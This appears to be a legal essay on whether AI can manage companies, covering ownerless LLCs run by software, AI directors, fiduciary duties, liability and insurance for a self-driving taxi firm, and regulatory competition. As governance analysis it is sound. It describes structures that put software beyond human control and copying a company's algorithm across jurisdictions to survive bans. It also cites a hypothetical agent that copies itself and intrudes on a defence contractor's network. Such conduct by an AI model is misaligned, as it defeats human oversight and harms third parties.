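Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of a corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's charter. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, concludes that a charter can eliminate the board, which would make the requirement that directors be human irrelevant. To test this, LoPucki formed a corporation with no board and put a limited liability company in charge of it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. A charter may transfer the board's powers only to a "person or persons", but the law treats a company as a person, and software could run that company.

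A successful registration doesn't show how a court would rule, and there are reasons to doubt LoPucki's reading. The Delaware Code's *§ 351 Management by stockholders* (2020) lets shareholders, instead of a board, manage a "close corporation", a special form for companies with few owners. If every charter could already abolish the board, the legislature would hardly have needed this section, though it also settles some details, such as whether shareholders must still meet to elect directors. Laster described Section 141(a) as the source of Delaware's "board-centric model". Armour and Eidenmüller mention the no-board reading only as one possibility.

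Even if LoPucki is right, under Section 141(a) whoever takes over the board's powers also takes over its duties, and shareholders who manage a close corporation are liable as directors would be. But if the new manager is a company with only $100 in the bank, a successful lawsuit against it can recover no more than that.

### Companies without owners

Founders could avoid the dispute by not forming a corporation. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible American form of business. Its owners, called members, can write almost any rules they like into its operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, explains how to put one under the control of software:

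1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

Through the LLC, the program can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and no human inside the company can overrule it. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, because the founder could, for example, hire a lawyer in advance to respond to lawsuits.

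Matt Scherer, a critic of the idea, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern replies that the founder can create two LLCs and make each a member of the other before leaving, so that both formally still have a member. Courts have accepted odd structures before, such as companies with a single owner, which once looked like a loophole and are now ordinary. One permissive state would also be enough, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where its founder formed it. Bayern's reply is a good one under current statutes, but he acknowledges that legislatures could change them.

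LoPucki agrees that such companies are possible and considers them a serious danger. A company that nobody controls has its greatest advantage in crime, because the police can't arrest it and the threat of prison can't deter it. It could also hide the fact that nobody controls it, since American states generally don't know who controls the companies they register. In 2018, LoPucki relied on commentators who believed that software as sophisticated as the best chess and Go programs could run a profitable business. Their view was too optimistic, given that Anthropic's shopkeeping agent was still losing money in 2025, but such agents have improved quickly since then.

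### Should an AI sit on the board?

Most proposals to relax the natural-person requirement would still keep humans on the board. In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), Zhaoyi Li argues that AI could supply the truly independent directors that decades of reform have failed to produce. (A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest.) These directors would owe duties of care and loyalty, with some adjustments because they are algorithms. Li borrows an idea from Eugene Volokh's work on robot judges, that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. On this view, the test should be whether an AI achieves what fiduciary law is meant to achieve, even if it doesn't fit the traditional definition of a fiduciary.

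Li concedes that AI directors would lack social connections, struggle with ethical dilemmas and perhaps dominate the discussion. The human directors would therefore have to judge which of the AI directors' contributions to use.

Fiduciary law relies partly on fiduciaries being able to pay for a breach of duty, and an AI has no money of its own. Shareholders might not lose much, since a Delaware charter can already excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Shareholders can also usually remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason, and they could do the same to an AI.

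*Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025) argues that each corporation should be allowed to decide whether to have AI directors, because they can be useful in ways humans can't, the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and a choice would suit American ideals such as freedom of contract. The last argument works better for investors, who can buy shares in another company if they dislike AI directors, than for outsiders such as pedestrians, who can't choose which company's taxi causes an accident.

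In *Codifying Command*, Kelley (2026) also wants AI to vote alongside human directors. Until the law changes, Kelley suggests approximating this through measures such as giving an AI a power of attorney, using a company as a "wrapper" around it, and delegating decisions to it in the bylaws. If a Delaware board could not take those decisions back, a shareholder might sue for abdication.

In *The Independence Illusion*, Resnick replies to Li that boards are built for "calibrated partiality, not neutrality". Delaware courts have treated directors as independent despite friendships that would worry most people. The board of Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, agreed to buy a struggling music service from his friend Jay-Z for $300 million. A court called this "a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' suit because friendship alone isn't a disqualifying conflict. In another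 case, however, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted a director's independence because the director co-owned an aeroplane with the person whose dealings were in question.

Resnick thinks lawmakers who really value independence should reconsider the requirement that directors be natural persons, and suggests that AI would be easier to correct because an algorithm can be patched, unlike a friendship.

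Directors who are partial to the chief executive have some advantages, since a chief executive may tell a friend about problems that a stranger would never hear of. But AI management would remove both these advantages and the problem Li wants to solve, because there would be no chief executive to befriend. An AI director's independence would then depend partly on whether it came from the same supplier as the AI management.

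### Duties for an AI manager

Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, objects to any manager, human or not, who is free of duty and accountability. Because managers hold power over other people's interests, the law requires a high standard of conduct from them. Rhee thinks an AI should not run a business if it can't meet that standard or if nobody can hold it to account.

Rhee thinks an AI could manage a company only if it were capable of being a legal person. Rhee also thinks the company's owners could impose fiduciary duties on the AI by contract, reserve some decisions for themselves and keep the right to remove it. The owners would have a reason to monitor the AI because they could be liable to outsiders themselves. Bayern's ownerless LLC would not qualify, because no owner is left to do these things.

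*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a company with human owners and AI managers. The paper starts with the problem that it is hard to work out which AI did what. In its example, someone lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and by then some of the agents no longer exist.

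In their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, every action would need a secure digital certificate linking it to the company and its registered human owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But an AI makes many decisions that no human sees, so the three authors also want the law to influence the AI directly. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. If the A-corp had to pay damages, its AI managers would have less to spend on their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid harm and to keep badly behaved AIs out of the company.

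The idea is attractive because it doesn't require AI to be conscious or to care about the law. But it works only if AI managers plan far enough ahead to protect the company's money, and the company has enough money to lose.

### A taxi company with little to lose

In an example with invented figures, a company owns one self-driving taxi and has total assets of $200,000. Each year there is a 1% chance that the taxi will cause $5 million in harm, so the expected harm is $50,000 a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000. Other people bear the remaining $48,000.

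Better sensors would cost the company $10,000 a year and halve the risk. They would prevent $25,000 of expected harm, so they are well worth buying, but they would save the company only $1,000. An AI that maximises the company's profit won't buy them.

Armour and Eidenmüller consider managers' liability one of the main restraints on companies that take risks at other people's expense. A human manager might still take such risks, but could hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. A company with no human managers lacks this restraint, so Armour and Eidenmüller focus on what they call algorithmic failure, in which an algorithm triggers an unlawful act that causes physical or financial harm.

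Much of company law helps investors and managers work together cheaply. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that in a self-driving corporation, the natural-person requirement would instead serve mainly to regulate the company, by ensuring that a human had the job of overseeing it. The owners of the taxi company might see the director only as an expense, because most of the benefit would go to pedestrians.

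However, the two authors think the traditional arguments for the requirement, transparency and accountability, are weak. They also point out that most legal systems already let a company act as the general partner in a partnership.

### Safeguard or scapegoat?

Swiss law shows how little a legally required human director might do. A Swiss director who properly delegates management to people is liable only for choosing, instructing and supervising them badly. Bayern and colleagues warn that courts might not extend this protection to a director who delegates to an autonomous system, and might treat the system's decisions as the director's own. A shareholder could protect the director from this risk by promising to cover any claims. The company would then have a human director who was legally responsible for everything but made no decisions and paid no claims.

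Without that promise, the director would have an incentive, but perhaps only a small one. Suppose the taxi company's director has savings of $300,000 and must pay for any harm the company can't cover. (This would be stricter than most current law, under which directors owe their duties mainly to the company.) The director's expected loss is $3,000 a year. Together, the director and the company now expect to lose $5,000 a year, a tenth of the expected harm, and the sensors would save them only $2,500. The company could also appoint a director with no savings.

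Directors may fear a ban from holding directorships, a criminal conviction or a ruined reputation more than losing money. A careful person facing these penalties would probably refuse the job unless it came with real control, so the threat of liability could force the company to give its director access to the safety records and the power to take the taxi off the road, which would make the director a safeguard. But if the company can find someone desperate or careless enough to accept the job without these powers, it has hired a scapegoat, and punishing that person after an accident won't make the next taxi safer.

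### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Armour and Eidenmüller would make the company itself strictly liable for algorithmic failure, so it would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. Under a negligence rule, many victims would get nothing, because a court would first have to decide how careful the company should have been. A company that took reasonable care could also put as many dangerous taxis on the road as it liked without paying for the accidents that still happened. But strict liability makes innovation more expensive.

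They would hold the company liable rather than its AI supplier, because the company chooses and deploys the system and can usually prevent harm most cheaply. This argument was more convincing when companies trained their own narrow models. A taxi company can't retrain a general-purpose model, so the developer may be better able to fix some of the model's faults.

The taxi example already assumes strict liability, since the company must pay whenever its taxi causes harm, but the company runs out of money. Armour and Eidenmüller reject a high minimum capital requirement because it would keep new firms out of the market, and a company in trouble may have lost its capital by the time it harms someone. They prefer compulsory insurance, and a self-driving company might have to prove that it was insured before it could register.

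The effect depends on how much harm the policy covers and how the insurer sets the premium. The table shows the company's expected yearly cost of premiums, accidents and sensors, leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit.

| Insurance | Cost without sensors | Cost with sensors | Does the company buy sensors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $11,000 | No |
| $1 million of cover, priced by risk | $12,000 | $16,000 | No |
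| $5 million of cover, priced by risk | $50,000 | $35,000 | Yes |
| $5 million of cover, same premium for every taxi | $50,000 | $60,000 | No |

If insurance covers all the harm and the premium reflects the risk, the sensors cut the premium from $50,000 to $25,000, so they are worth their cost. If insurance covers only $1 million, the company still ignores most of the harm. If the premium is the same whether or not the company takes precautions, victims get their money, but the company has no financial reason to prevent accidents because the insurer pays for them.

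Insurance also affects whether the taxi is profitable to run. If the taxi earns $40,000 a year before these costs, the uninsured company makes $38,000 on average while causing $50,000 of harm. With full cover priced by risk, the company loses $10,000 without the sensors and makes $5,000 with them, so it can profit only by running the safer taxi.

Armour and Eidenmüller expect private insurers to price these risks better than a government agency would. That is plausible for taxis, which have frequent accidents and produce plenty of data, but less so for an AI that runs a chemicals company, where the insurer may have no comparable cases. Even with taxis, insurers rely on accidents being mostly independent, and thousands of taxis might use the same software. One faulty update could then cause hundreds of accidents in a week.

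### Shareholders' liability and permitted goals

The law could instead make shareholders pay. Limited liability normally protects them from losing more than they invested, but in 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman argued for unlimited pro rata liability to the victims of a company's wrongs. After a $5 million accident, the taxi company could pay $200,000, and its shareholders would owe the remaining $4.8 million. A shareholder with 1% of the shares would owe $48,000, and a parent company with all of them would owe the whole $4.8 million. The parent would then have a strong reason to buy the sensors, if it had enough assets of its own.

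Making shareholders liable suits a subsidiary with one rich parent better than a listed company with thousands of shareholders. Armour and Eidenmüller worry that it would discourage people from investing in risky but useful businesses. They also expect shareholders who can pay to become harder to find, because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies. With Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other, a victim who followed the chain would never reach a human. Insurance doesn't depend on finding an owner who can pay, as long as the insurer is solvent.

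Their remaining proposal is the legal corridor of permitted goals, within which founders would have to keep the company's objectives. It could rule out some companies before they harmed anybody, but a car owned by a taxi company with an acceptable goal can still run somebody over. They recognise this, so they combine the corridor with liability and insurance. The corridor also relies on founders to declare that AI controls their company, and if LoPucki is right about how little states know, the most dangerous founders could avoid it by not declaring.

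### Competition among lawmakers

If a country adopted all these rules, companies might register elsewhere. Armour and Eidenmüller expect a race to the bottom, at least in the short run, because many governments want to attract investment in AI. They mention Swiss fears that the canton of Zug, a centre for cryptocurrency firms, would lose business to places with looser laws.

Some countries apply the law of the place where a company's management is located, wherever it is registered. This can work for human managers, who have homes and offices, but a self-driving company can arrange to be managed from the place where it is registered.

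LoPucki thinks this competition makes regulation virtually impossible, because a company can easily move to another jurisdiction. Copying its software would also help a company controlled by an algorithm survive a ban. Suppose ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. If a company has a copy in all ten, on average one copy would survive. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

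Armour and Eidenmüller think it naive to rely on voluntary cooperation between countries. They see better prospects in the EU, which can bind its members, and suggest that international bodies draft model laws. They also think Delaware would be unwise to join the race and could instead compete by offering companies legal and technical tools.

Competition threatens some of these rules more than others. A city can require $5 million of insurance from every taxi on its streets, whether the owner is registered in Delaware or the Cayman Islands. A natural-person requirement is easier to avoid, because it usually depends on where the company is registered. Liability and insurance rules are therefore probably more robust for businesses with a physical presence, but they would be much harder to enforce against an online business that can serve customers from anywhere.

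### From the manager's fault to the company's

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects the law to rely less on individual managers. In British and Canadian law, a company is generally liable because a person did something wrong and the law attributes that wrong to the company. If an AI causes harm that no person intended or could have foreseen, there may be no wrong to attribute. Some American courts have instead combined the acts and knowledge of several employees. Petrin would like courts to ask whether the company as a whole was careful enough.

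Recent cases already focus on the organisation behind the AI. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. An American court refused to dismiss a claim that the companies behind another chatbot owed a duty of care to a child who had died by suicide, and the parties later settled. Neither the tribunal nor the court had to decide whether the AI itself had done wrong. Petrin therefore thinks existing law can handle most harm from AI for now, and doubts that strict liability for all uses of AI is justified when some are far more dangerous than others. Petrin also opposes making AI a legal person, partly because the people and companies behind it could use that status to avoid liability.

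Directors' personal judgment still matters to courts. In a 2026 case about directors' duties, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that AI could help directors understand their papers but held that it "cannot displace judgment". Petrin expects this to change as AI becomes capable enough to make a human "decider" look unwise. Managers would then be stewards who make sure the company has suitable systems and controls. Courts would judge them on that, if their personal liability mattered at all.

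This would help victims, because they would no longer have to find a human at fault in a company that might not have one. But it would also give directors less reason to be careful, and it would not give the taxi company more money to pay damages. A court could award the full $5 million without blaming any director, and the victims would still collect only $200,000 unless the company was insured.
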